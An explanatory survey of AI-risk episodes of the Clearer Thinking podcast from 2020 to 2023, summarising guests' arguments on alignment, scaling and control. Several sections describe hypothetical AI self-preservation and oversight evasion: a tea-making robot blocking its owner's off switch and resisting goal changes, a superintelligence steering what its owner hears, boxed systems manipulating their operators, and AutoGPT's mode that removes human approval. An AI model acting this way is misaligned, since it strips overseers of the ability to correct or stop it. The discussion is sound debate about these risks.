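# AI risk on Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast, 2020 to 2025

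## What the podcast is and which episodes deal with AI

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is a weekly conversation podcast about what its host calls "ideas that matter". Greenberg is a mathematician who founded Clearer Thinking, a website with free tools for better reasoning and self-improvement, and Spark Wave, a company that starts other companies. He began recording in August 2020, and the first ten episodes, including Clearer Thinking's *THINKERS Workshop* (2020), came out together on 14 October 2020. The podcast had 295 episodes by the end of 2025.

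Most episodes have nothing to do with AI. Guests have talked about psychotherapy, cults, climate change and the economics of nightclubs. Artificial intelligence is one of eleven topics that Clearer Thinking lists for the show, but it comes up repeatedly. Guests who have discussed it include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the founder of a campaign to pause AI development and, in one episode, a language model.

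Several terms recur in the AI episodes. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Examples include GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the models behind ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The worry behind many of these episodes is that a misaligned superintelligence would pose such a risk.

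### A conversation, not an interview

Each guest brings four or five ideas, which they and Greenberg spend the hour exploring. In Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022), Greenberg distinguished this format from an interview, in which the host recedes until listeners may forget he is there. He said that in a good conversation, two people build something together. Listeners told him in a survey that he talks far more than most hosts. He also dislikes episodes that revolve around a new book, because the author repeats points already made fifty times elsewhere.

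Many guests who discuss AI arrive with a set speech. Greenberg described guests who had given their talk on many podcasts and then floundered when he questioned a premise. He concluded only that nobody had asked them before, not that they were wrong. In Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), he gave the example of a guest whose biological research could be misused. He would rather ask how confident they can be that nobody will use it to hurt people than how they keep it safe, which invites a list of precautions. The same question would work just as well for someone who builds AI systems.

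Greenberg's temperament, however, inclines him to go easy on guests. He puts himself at about the 78th percentile for agreeableness, and a common complaint in the listener survey was that he let guests off too lightly. In April 2022 he said he was working on it. He usually challenges guests by saying "I would have thought that..." or by asking how they would answer an argument, so that listeners hear enough to judge for themselves. He says it hardly matters whether he agrees. So an objection he raises in an AI episode may just be the best counterargument he could think of at the time, rather than his own opinion.

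The format also means that episodes about AI often cover other topics. Questions for the policy researcher Helen Toner in February 2025 ranged from the AI race between the US and China to whether most horses fear humans. Two of the eight questions for the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in December 2023 concerned AI. The AI researcher Danny Hernandez discussed the growth of computing power and then what it means to "take ownership" of a friendship. Episodes last an hour or an hour and a half, so the mix of topics limits how deeply they can cover AI. It also brings discussion of AI to people who subscribed for the therapy episodes.

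The questions for Connor Leahy, who runs an alignment company, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, were only about AI.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

From the podcast's launch, many guests came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The rationalist community is a loose group of people interested in better reasoning. It formed around the site LessWrong, where AI risk was an early concern. Guests in the first batch of episodes included Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, an EA charity that gives career advice, and Anna Salamon, who had worked on existential risk from AI and was then with the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

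Judging by the published questions, several of these early guests discussed topics other than AI. Salamon talked about "lines of retreat" in social life. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), talked about postmodernism and the beliefs people hide. Joe Carlsmith, who researches risks to humanity's long-term future, talked about utopia and guilt.

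The audience overlaps with these communities too. In the 200th episode, Greenberg recalled a listener survey in which the most popular label was "lifelong learner". Other common choices included rationalist and effective altruist, or aspiring versions of them. He recorded the October 2023 episode with the journalist Dylan Matthews live at an EA conference in New York.

A host who draws guests from circles that took AI risk seriously early on will book many worried guests. That doesn't make their arguments any weaker, but their number is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

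### The AI and forecasting episodes

The table below includes an episode if its title is about AI, or if its show notes (the questions and guest biography published with each episode) include a question about the dangers of AI or about alignment. It also includes an episode if its title is about forecasting or its show notes have more than one question on the subject. This rule excludes the January 2021 episode with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which had only one question on prediction markets.

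The one exception is the episode with the philosopher Toby Ord. Its notes never mention AI, but its subject was existential risk as a whole, and his book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest such risk this century.

Some episodes that narrowly failed the test could reasonably have been included. Several questions for Daniel Kahneman's episode compared machine and human judgment, and one for David Chalmers was about whether current AI models are conscious. The biography of Liv Boeree, a poker champion turned educator, lists AI risk as a main focus, but none of the questions for her episode mentions it. Because conversations wander, an episode that fails the test may still include some discussion of AI.

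The table covers October 2020 to mid-December 2021, mid-June 2023 to late May 2024, late February to early May 2025, and the end of October to December 2025. It is not a full list, since it leaves out 2022 and the first months of 2023. The dates come from the podcast feeds, as given in My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* and Play Podcasts' *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*. The dates on the official site are often a day later.

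| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mar 2021 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist, University of Louisville | Superintelligence and Consciousness |
| 22 May 2021 | Robert Miles | Maker of YouTube videos on AI safety | AI Safety and Solutions |
| 15 Jul 2021 | Toby Ord | Philosopher, Oxford | How can we save the world? |
| 15 Sep 2021 | Ben Todd | CEO, 80,000 Hours | How to use your career to have a large impact |
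| 30 Sep 2021 | GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon | Language model; former Google Brain researcher | An interview with an A.I. |
| 14 Jun 2023 | Reid Hoffman | Co-founder, LinkedIn | Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough? |
| 21 Jun 2023 | Connor Leahy | CEO, Conjecture | Will AI destroy civilization in the near future? |
| 26 Jul 2023 | Joel Lehman | Machine learning researcher, formerly OpenAI | AI creativity and love |
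| 16 Aug 2023 | Gavin Leech | Co-founder, Arb Research | Can we choose who we are? |
| 23 Aug 2023 | Danny Hernandez | Early researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | How quickly is AI advancing? And should you be working in the field? |
| 7 Sep 2023 | Robin Hanson | Economist, George Mason University | Systems of governance built on prediction markets |
| 13 Sep 2023 | Geoffrey Miller | Evolutionary psychologist | Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories? |
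| 4 Oct 2023 | Dylan Matthews | Senior correspondent, Vox | Journalism in the age of AI |
| 6 Dec 2023 | Darren McKee | Author of *Uncontrollable* | We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined |
| 20 Dec 2023 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Blogger on AI | Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit |
| 24 Jan 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | AI safety researcher, DeepMind | How can AIs know what we want if *we* don't even know? |
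| 20 Mar 2024 | Jeff Sebo | Philosopher, New York University | Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs? |
| 15 Apr 2024 | Will MacAskill | Philosopher, Oxford; EA co-founder | What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal? |
| 24 Apr 2024 | Joep Meindertsma | Founder, PauseAI | Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely? |
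| 26 Feb 2025 | Helen Toner | Director of strategy, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board |

None of the 21 episodes from 2020 qualifies. In 2021, 5 of the 63 episodes up to mid-December do, or about one in thirteen. The share rises to 10 of 29, roughly one in three, between 14 June and the end of 2023, then falls to 4 of 21 from January to late May 2024. In the two stretches of 2025, only the Toner episode qualifies among the 21 that Play Podcasts lists.

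Ten of 29 probably slightly overstates the share of AI episodes in the second half of 2023, because the count happens to start with two in a row. Without them it is 8 of 27, which is not very different. Counting only episodes with AI or superintelligence in the title still shows a rise and then a fall, from 3 of 63 in 2021 to 6 of 29 in 2023, then 3 of 21 in 2024 and 1 of 21 in 2025.

The show had reached episode 190 by the end of 2023. Play Podcasts dates episode 300 to 11 February 2026, which puts episode 295 at the end of 2025. By that numbering, the show released 105 episodes in 2024 and 2025, or about one a week.

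### What Greenberg himself has said about AI

Greenberg has asked other people many questions about AI, but he said very little about it in the episodes where he was the one answering. In the 100th episode, in April 2022, he told listeners that he had studied machine learning in some depth. His only other remark on AI was a response to a joke by his colleague Uri Bram, who had fed listeners' questions to GPT-3 and used it to generate more. Bram introduced the model as another big fan of the show, and Greenberg objected that it could not be a fan because it "doesn't have consciousness".

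In the same episode, when asked for his theory with the least factual basis, he offered one about consciousness. He suspects that natural selection favored consciousness because it helps creatures survive, though he could not say how. He did not apply the idea to machines.

The 200th episode, in March 2024, followed the run of AI guests in 2023. In it, Greenberg reviewed what he had learned about therapy, political argument, climate change and enlightenment, but did not mention AI. In August 2024, he and the producer, Josh Castle, discussed "categories of AI risks", fitness for public office, political polarization and Kahneman's legacy, according to the one-sentence description of Clearer Thinking's *Bonus episode for supporters!* (2024). The description does not list the categories.

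Greenberg's fullest statement is on a narrower topic, watermarking. In Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (11 July 2025), he defended his view that every large AI company should watermark the text its models write, so that a checker can later tell whether a given model wrote a passage.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by probability. He explained that the watermark splits the vocabulary in half at each step, making one half slightly more likely and the other slightly less, with a different split for each token. Readers don't notice, but someone who can reconstruct the splits can count how often the chosen token came from the favored half.

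Ordinary human writing should land there about half the time. Suppose watermarked text lands there 60% of the time (an invented figure). In 100 tokens, that is 60 hits instead of the expected 50, and ordinary writing would score at least that high by luck about three times in a hundred. In 400 tokens, it is 240 hits instead of 200, which would happen by luck only a few times in a hundred thousand. This is why Greenberg said that confidence grows exponentially with length, and why he immediately conceded Castle's point that a three-word answer would be nearly impossible to check.

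A listener objected that companies may have held back from watermarking AI text because it can't be done reliably. Greenberg first made the case for that view, saying that people will write software to strip the watermark, have another AI rephrase the text, or switch to a model that doesn't watermark. He accepted these points but replied, in part, that someone involved had told him at least one company has a version that really works, which listeners have to take on trust.

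The better part of his reply was that a student who wants to cheat would have to find a way around the watermark and could never be sure it had worked. He thinks even a small chance of getting caught deters many people. His examples were homework, job applications and AI-written replies on Reddit.

The argument from friction is good, but it depends on nearly everyone taking part. Greenberg thought this was feasible because there are so few large producers, and he named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. His reasoning leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, which people can run on their own machines without adding the watermark.

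## Episodes before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

In spring 2021, Greenberg's guests Roman Yampolskiy and Robert Miles talked about hypothetical machines that pursue a goal somebody has given them, and set out most of the classic arguments for worrying about AI. His AI episodes in autumn 2021 and October 2022 were about GPT-3, a program that guesses the next word. It isn't obvious how well the classic arguments apply to such a program.

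### Orders, advisors and everything in between

Yampolskiy began his research believing that people could control a superintelligence. By the time he recorded the Clearer Thinking episode *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), he thought every part of a solution was either known to be impossible or very likely impossible.

Yampolskiy reached this view by asking what control would consist of. At one extreme, the machine carries out a person's orders to the letter, like a genie in a story, so a machine told to cure cancer could do it by killing everyone. At the other extreme, an "ideal advisor" knows what is good for people better than they do and acts without asking. People might be delighted with its decisions, but they would no longer be making them, and they might never get that power back. In between, the machine consults its owner, but because it is much smarter, it also controls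 which facts the owner hears. Yampolskiy concluded that every arrangement is either unsafe or not really control.

Greenberg raised the objection that most newcomers make, that such an intelligent machine should work out what an order meant, just as a friend sent to fetch a drink knows not to bring poison. Yampolskiy replied that the friend is still guessing, and might not know whether to bring Coke or vodka. This is a weak reply, because the fear about superintelligence is of much worse mistakes than bringing the wrong drink. Greenberg gave a better answer, that Google also guesses what people mean but a bad search result doesn't cause a disaster, so the danger depends on how much the machine can do. Yampolskiy doubted that restricting it to answering questions would help, because people act on answers and can phrase almost anything as a question, including how to win an election.

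Yampolskiy's case against the advisor is weaker than his case against orders. A patient under anesthetic doesn't control the surgeon either, and accepts this because the operation ends. The advisor's power would be frightening if it were permanent, but Yampolskiy said only that it might be.

Greenberg also suggested training a machine to predict what people would approve of. Yampolskiy said Facebook already does something like this, and the result is increasingly odd videos about a flat Earth. A superintelligence might instead work out what a wiser, better-educated version of someone would want, but Yampolskiy saw that version as a stranger who might like wine and theatre when he likes beer and the circus.

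Even if we knew exactly what each person wanted, eight billion people would still disagree. Yampolskiy proposed giving everyone their own virtual universe so that nobody would have to compromise. He admitted that whoever ran the computers hosting these universes would control everyone's reality.

### What a goal leaves out

In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles explained more exactly why orders go wrong. He described a utility maximizer, an idealized agent whose utility function gives every possible state of the world a number. The agent picks the action that it predicts will lead to the state with the highest number.

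Suppose the owner of a company makes that number the balance of a bank account. The owner also cares about family, staying alive and not breaking the law, but none of these are in the function. In almost any ordinary world, something can still be sacrificed for a little more money, and a maximizer searches for every such trade. Even if the owner adds the 20 things that matter most, the maximizer can still sacrifice the 21st.

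Greenberg distinguished two problems. The first is that some ways of raising the balance are bad in themselves, such as hacking the bank, or pointless, such as taking out a huge loan. The second is that a world in which the balance is as high as possible would be terrible however the machine got there. Miles was reluctant to predict specific harmful actions, because any example sounds silly and is probably not what the machine would do.

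Miles argued that capping the goal, so that the machine gets no credit for anything above a million dollars, would not fix the problem. Every bad way of getting a million would still be allowed, and the machine could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. If a plan works with probability *p* and otherwise yields nothing, its expected utility is *p* × 1,000,000, which is 990,000 at 99% and 999,000 at 99.9%. The machine therefore still gains by overshooting wildly, or by building equipment to check the balance again and again. The gains soon become tiny, but the function has no penalty for checking.

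### Instrumental convergence

Miles then explained why very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behavior. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step toward it. One person might want to cure cancer, another to win a marathon and a third to build a good stamp collection. All three would want money, and we can predict this without knowing how they plan to use it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with different terminal goals tend to share instrumental goals like this one.

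For an AI system, the shared goals would include getting resources and staying switched on. Miles's example was a robot that makes tea. Its utility is 1 if there is a cup of tea on the desk and 0 if there isn't. On the way to the kitchen it is about to knock over a vase, and its owner runs for the off switch. If the owner reaches the switch, the robot scores 0. If blocking the owner gives it, say, a 90% chance of finishing the tea, blocking has an expected utility of 0.9, so the robot would block the owner even if it had no fear of death.

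A smarter robot would be worse, because it might avoid the vase while the owner could reach the switch, then smash the vase as soon as the owner couldn't.

The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. Miles imagined a pill that would make a parent perfectly happy for life if they first killed their children. Nobody would take it, because people judge that future by their current values. A robot whose goal is to get tea would likewise resist being given a different goal.

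Greenberg suggested that the problem begins when a system is smart enough to notice what its owner is about to do. Miles framed it instead in terms of generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays far better than any human, but it considers only moves in Go, so it can't consider being unplugged. A system that reasons about the whole world can take that possibility into account, and its ability then determines how likely people are to lose.

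This is a strong argument about agents that plan toward a fixed goal. Miles himself said that nothing real behaves exactly like a utility maximizer. Greenberg answered that real AI systems often do have a score to maximize, which is true of their training. But a system trained using a score need not make plans to raise it, and the argument applies only to systems that make such plans.

### The proposed fixes

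Greenberg asked Miles about a series of safety proposals, several of which he had also raised with Yampolskiy. Both guests rejected "boxing", which limits the machine to communicating through something like a text terminal. The person reading the text becomes the weak point, like an office worker who gets a call from a hacker claiming to be from IT.

Miles was more specific than Yampolskiy about learning human preferences from examples. He said a program can learn to tell good outcomes from bad ones much as it learns to tell cats from dogs, but problems arise when a powerful system looks for the highest-scoring outcome, because that outcome will be unlike anything in the training data. He gave the example of an image classifier that labeled a picture as a panda with 60% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for a human to notice, it labeled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

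Another proposal is to penalize the machine for changing the world. A tea-making robot told to leave everything as it found it might try to stop a colleague from making coffee. Its designers could instead tell it to keep the world close to how it would have been had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous in a car already moving at 70 miles an hour. The robot might also try to deliver the tea while keeping its owner as thirsty as before. Deciding which changes matter requires understanding human values, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

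The guests differed over debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Miles found the idea powerful. If one system says that a long proof is valid and the other points to a faulty line, the judge only has to check that line. Yampolskiy compared the judge to a juror whom two lawyers are trying to manipulate, and Greenberg shared his worry that truth might have no advantage. Debate looks much more promising for questions like the one in Miles's example, where a single faulty line settles the matter, which usually isn't possible in elections and trials.

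Miles was most enthusiastic about methods that use AI systems to help build safer and more capable ones, such as iterated amplification. He reasoned that if safety made a system slower to build or less useful, a reckless competitor would finish first.

Greenberg said the discussion reminded him of people trying to design perpetual motion machines, with each idea failing at the last step. Miles thought the mistake was trying to contain an unsafe system instead of building one with the right goals from the start. Greenberg pointed out that altruistic people exist and nobody needs protection from them.

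He also asked whether these failures came from a lack of common sense. Miles said that developers didn't know how to write code telling a machine to work out what a person meant and then do it. That answer is now dated, because chatbots routinely interpret ordinary requests sensibly. Miles's underlying distinction has held up better, because a system can understand what someone wants without being built to pursue it.

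### Why so few people worried, and why they might build it anyway

Yampolskiy was writing a paper on skepticism about AI risk and had collected about 30 reasons people doubt the risk. Some researchers are skeptical because their jobs and reputations depend on AI research. Others have seen decades of slow progress and expect another "AI winter", when funding falls sharply. Some think human-level AI is impossible, or that anything that smart would be nice.

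Greenberg answered the last of these by pointing to smart sociopaths and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He replied to people who thought the problem was centuries away that uncertainty made him more nervous, because he couldn't justify a very low probability for the next 25 years. This is a better argument than Yampolskiy's remarks about motives, since a researcher with a career at stake may still be right, and people who study AI risk also have careers at stake.

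Greenberg pointed out that if every careful group responds to Miles's worry about reckless rivals by trying to build AGI before a careless one does, the result is an arms race. Miles connected this to the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when many parties can each take a risky step alone, the one that does so has probably misjudged it. Greenberg imagined 20 governments considering a harmful scheme to cool the planet. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 governments it is over 99%.

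### Interviewing GPT-3

In *An interview with an A.I.*, a Clearer Thinking episode dated 1 October 2021 on the official site, Greenberg questioned GPT-3, and Josh Castle read its answers aloud. In his opening text, Greenberg told the model that it was "amazingly intelligent" and was giving a podcast interview. GPT-3 then continued the conversation.

People who demonstrate a language model often pick the best of many attempts, so Greenberg limited himself to two per answer. He disclosed that he had taken a third once or twice, redone one section with a different prompt, and joined several long pieces together.

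The model's output included a firm claim to be intelligent and a decent definition of intelligence, whose wording Greenberg couldn't find on Google. It also included a step-by-step account of how the model had arrived at the definition. Greenberg believed none of this account, since the model only generates likely text.

When he asked whether humans should fear AI, GPT-3 first answered that it didn't know, then that they shouldn't. It began repeating itself, so he adjusted a setting that discourages repetition. Later, GPT-3 said that advanced technology is hard to control because it is "too complicated". It proposed a debate on whether human-level AI already existed, but immediately conceded that it was dumber than a human and not conscious.

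When asked to impersonate the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, the model wrote that reducing the dangers of advanced AI was in some ways more important than developing it. As Singer, it also defended reasons for action that have nothing to do with consequences, an odd position for a utilitarian.

After a certain sound effect in the second half, GPT-3 wrote Greenberg's lines as well as its own. Castle revealed this afterward and asked listeners whether they had noticed.

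None of this is good evidence of what the model believed, or whether it believed anything. Greenberg had described its answers as wise and insightful in his prompt, and he observed on air that it had no stable beliefs. He said that a person who contradicted themselves so often would be a liar, but that calling a text generator one was probably unfair.

Yampolskiy had proposed a test of consciousness that doesn't rely on a machine's account of itself. The tester shows the machine new optical illusions and asks, in multiple-choice form, what it experiences. If it got 100 right, he would conclude that it had experienced them in some way. Greenberg objected that a program could map a picture to the right answer without feeling anything, much as image classifiers mistake a doctored picture of a dog for a cat. Yampolskiy accepted the comparison and said that the classifier was having a cat experience.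 He thought current neural networks probably had rudimentary consciousness, while Greenberg put the probability quite low. The test can show that a machine processes illusions as people do, but they disagreed about whether such processing involves experience. They agreed that whether a machine is conscious hardly matters for safety, and Yampolskiy joked that someone running from a killer robot doesn't care whether it has feelings.

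### What Nixon inferred about AGI

Between the two halves of the interview, Greenberg talked to Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher, who said that GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. Yet it could translate, write code or do arithmetic after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

GPT-3 was far more general than the game-playing systems that many researchers had considered the most likely route to AGI. But it learned by imitating human writing, so Nixon expected it to struggle to surpass the best human writing. AlphaGo's successors didn't have this limit, because they improved by playing against themselves and the rules decided who won. Greenberg asked whether a model might still beat people by averaging out their errors and reading more than anyone could. Nixon granted that it might be superhuman in speed, but he hadn't seen one outperform the best humans. On balance,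 he thought this kind of general intelligence would now arrive sooner.

Nixon allowed one exception to this ceiling, which was a task that forces a model to do better than people. Developers later found such tasks, including mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Nixon was right about the exception, but at least in mathematics, models are no longer limited by imitating people.

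He was less hopeful about control because developers were training these models on so much text that they lost track of what a model might learn, and nobody could interpret a model's inner layers well. He expected developers to rely on carefully written prompts and on filters that block bad output.

### Sutskever on prediction and understanding

In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who helped develop GPT-3, argued that guessing the next word well enough requires understanding. For example, the next word on the last page of a mystery novel might be the culprit's name. A reader who has followed the clues can narrow it down to two or three suspects, so a program that consistently guesses such names well must have grasped something important about the plot.

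Sutskever called this an intuitive argument and admitted that "understanding" is a vague idea. Prediction has the advantage that researchers can measure it and then improve it.

The argument is convincing for a program that predicts extremely well, but less so for any particular model. If there are ten equally likely suspects and a model narrows them to two, it removes log₂(10/2), or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty on a single word. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 words, that is an improvement of about 0.00002 bits per word. A model could have an excellent average score and still be very bad at solving murders. A model that names the murderer correctly might have memorized the ending, or learned that the culprit is usually the least likely suspect. To find out, a researcher would have to test it on new mysteries.

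Greenberg had seen GPT-3 reproduce sentences from famous books and raised the issue of memorization. Sutskever replied that memorizing and generalizing are compatible. In an idealized form of statistical reasoning, one can keep every function that fits the training data perfectly, average their predictions and still do well on new cases.

### Whether scaling has a limit

Sutskever said that GPT-3 had required thousands of graphics chips running for weeks, a network design called the transformer, and a belief that bigger networks would work. He thought researchers had lacked that belief partly because people who work with a system every day feel its limits keenly. Academic researchers also kept testing on the same fixed datasets, where a bigger network gains little without more data.

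He expected this approach to go "extremely far", though not necessarily all the way. He said a GPT model scaled up with no other changes probably wouldn't beat the world chess champion unless someone had put a lot of superb chess data online. He also thought people knew fewer subjects than GPT-3 but knew them more deeply, and chose what to read far more carefully. The Olympiad results have made his point about depth out of date, at least in mathematics.

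Some critics said that neural networks can't reason in symbols. He replied that GPT-3 did much better at mathematics when asked to show its steps, and that the brain is also a neural network and can reason in symbols. He thought that if biological neurons turned out to be more complicated than artificial ones, the main consequence would be a need for more computing power.

His emphasis later changed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* recounts his example from that episode of a man who lost his emotions and then took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever took this as a clue to what machine learning might be missing, although the writer doubts that the man lost all emotion.

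### The dangers Sutskever discussed

Sutskever named two broad dangers: people could use powerful AI in terrible ways, and careless design could lead to outcomes nobody intended. Greenberg then offered three categories of his own and asked about each.

The first was harm from existing, narrow systems, such as spam or racial bias. Sutskever said that OpenAI let customers use its models only through a service it could monitor, and restricted what they could do. Greenberg asked about copycats a year or two behind OpenAI. Sutskever agreed that they were a harder problem, and pointed to principles that OpenAI had drawn up with two other companies, Cohere and AI21. OpenAI had expected propaganda to be a major use of GPT-3, but had looked for it and found none. He suggested that governments might already be able to hire people cheaply enough to write it.

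Greenberg's second category was concentration of power, for instance in a company that owned 100 million AI workers. Sutskever thought the concern was real, because the most capable systems need the biggest computing clusters. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' returns so that it wouldn't have to maximize revenue at all costs. Sutskever expected capabilities to grow gradually, and compared GPT-3 to self-driving cars, which were promising but didn't yet work well enough. Driverless taxis have since become a paid service in several American cities.

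The third was a superintelligence that nobody controls. Sutskever called superintelligence "one hell of a thing" and credited effective altruists with thinking about it early. Greenberg relayed their view that nobody should build such a system before knowing how to make it safe. Sutskever said he would comment on this rather than answer it. OpenAI had given up its early plan to publish everything and now released its systems slowly, and he expected other labs to become more careful too. But he also said, without giving an argument, that it was "not possible to not build AI". When Greenberg asked whether the leading groups would cooperate instead of racing, Sutskever saw "a pretty good chance" of it, but only among Western groups.

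The episode came out on 27 October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. Its title now describes Sutskever as "ChatGPT Co-Creator", so someone at Clearer Thinking must have added those words later. The biography on the same page still calls him one of the architects of "the GPT models", and the conversation is entirely about GPT-3 and its possible successors.

### AI in other early episodes

AI also came up in conversations about other topics. The questions for Toby Ord in July 2021, as listed by My Podcast Data, covered the gravest natural and technological threats to humanity and "differential technological development", which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. That same month, Catie Cuan, a dancer and robotics researcher, discussed whether robots still need human training and whether they can make art.

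In September 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours talked about AI as a cause people could devote their careers to. Later that year, Daniel Kahneman compared machine judgment with human judgment. In 2022, Alyssa Vance discussed common mistakes about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, joined the scientist Michael Nielsen for an episode on effective altruism.

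## Episodes in the year after ChatGPT, 2023

In June 2023, Spencer Greenberg released three conversations about AI with guests who disagreed about its development. Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, thought nobody could stop language models and was writing software that used them. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, wanted AI development to go faster. Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture, wanted governments to stop it.

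The podcast had been slow to take up the subject after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. None of the 13 titles that Play Podcasts lists from 7 December to 1 March mentions AI. By June, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had asked labs in an open letter to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months.

### Rutt on what language models do

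In Greenberg's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), Rutt explained that language models make things up when the correlations between words in their training text are weak, producing something plausible instead. His favorite test was to ask for the ten most prominent guests on his own podcast. GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, got about five right and filled the rest of the list with people he might plausibly have invited. GPT-4 got nine or ten right. Greenberg tried the same question about his own podcast. Five of the names were real guests, and a couple of the others were people he had been planning to invite.

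Rutt said these models weren't conscious. He compared them to Broca's area, a part of the brain that produces speech, and expected the big advances to come from software built around them. His own program for screenwriters has a model expand a one-sentence idea into a synopsis, then feeds the synopsis back to get scenes.

Rutt listed six risks. In the best known, a machine designs a smarter successor, which does the same, until one of them takes over. Rutt saw no chance of this coming directly from language models and put it about 20 years away, though Greenberg pointed out that 20 years is not very long. The other five risks don't require a superintelligence. Governments and advertisers could misuse existing AI, or AI could speed up an economy that is already wrecking the environment. People could hand over decisions until they forget how to make them. Computer rooms and power plants could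 slowly crowd out living things, though Rutt wasn't very worried about that. He was more worried that software agents would read the internet for people and put another layer between them and reality.

Greenberg suggested that a few companies might end up doing most of the world's thinking. Rutt doubted this at first, but changed his mind after imagining a hedge fund that wrote better films and books than anyone else, and added it as his seventh risk.

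He compared the open letter to "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". The method for building these models was public, and he thought a single cryptocurrency millionaire could pay for one. He welcomed open-source models and expected one as good as GPT-4 within six months, while Greenberg guessed they would lag by six months to two years. Open models caught up with GPT-4 only in 2024, which fits Greenberg's estimate better.

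### Hoffman's case for speed

In Greenberg's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), Hoffman gave three arguments against slowing AI development. First, billions of people have no doctor or a bad school, and each month of delay keeps them waiting for the medical assistant and tutor that AI could put on every smartphone. Second, larger models had proved easier to align, a claim he rated "a little bit better than a hypothesis, a little bit worse than a proof". Third, the leading companies cared about safety, so slowing them would help less careful rivals.

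Hoffman thought people exaggerated the threat to jobs. He argued that a company whose salespeople become ten times as productive won't want fewer of them, because it can always use more sales. He made an exception for customer service. Greenberg explained the difference with a chain of tasks in which A must happen before B, and B before C. Speeding up A alone produces nothing extra, so the company needs fewer people doing A.

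Hoffman replied that companies compete, so they would spend the savings on other work. But a company can spend the same budget on very different workers. Greenberg imagined a factory that replaces its workers with robots and hires a few well-paid technicians to repair them. Hoffman said that AI was mostly affecting well-paid professionals, and that it could help people retrain and find work. His point about retraining assumes there will be enough jobs to retrain for, and people worry that there won't be.

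Hoffman disagreed with Rutt about open models, although he had spent about 11 years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software. He argued that anyone with a copy of an open model could retrain it to remove the safeguards, whereas a company that runs a model as a service can keep logs and notice someone trying to build a bomb. Greenberg doubted this would be enough, since open models would always be about a year behind. Hoffman agreed but hoped that better models could defend people, for example by spotting scams. Greenberg thought scammers would move to channels nobody was monitoring.

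### Leahy's case that the danger is near

Leahy's basic argument in Greenberg's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) was instrumental convergence, which Miles had explained two years earlier. Leahy added that the problem was urgent, because GPT-4 was already very capable even though he thought its makers had used some of the dumbest methods available. He predicted that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, and said that anyone who expected this to stop should explain why.

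Greenberg objected that people have always predicted the end of the world and been wrong. Leahy said that anyone who reasons this way about a technology is bound to be wrong when it matters. Greenberg compared such a person to a chicken that expects to live because nobody has slaughtered it yet. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to Leahy, because he expected the recent past to continue.

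His newest evidence was AutoGPT, a program that turns GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop. The user types in a goal, and GPT-4 writes a list of steps and then a command, such as searching the web, saving a note or running code. AutoGPT carries out the command, then prompts GPT-4 with the result to get the next one. Leahy once told it to do impressive scientific work, and it searched for promising fields, chose cancer research, saved a note about a class of compounds and started looking for papers. By default the user approves each command, but a "continuous mode" removes that check.

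Leahy considered AutoGPT too primitive to be dangerous, but he was struck by how people used it. Earlier debates had been about whether a superintelligence could persuade people to release it from an isolated computer, and now hobbyists were connecting agents to the internet for fun. In an early version he tried, the example goal was to make as much money as possible. The hobbyists' behavior is strong evidence that people won't keep AI isolated, though it doesn't show what a more capable agent would do. Leahy thought the remaining flaws were engineering problems, and he was largely right, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

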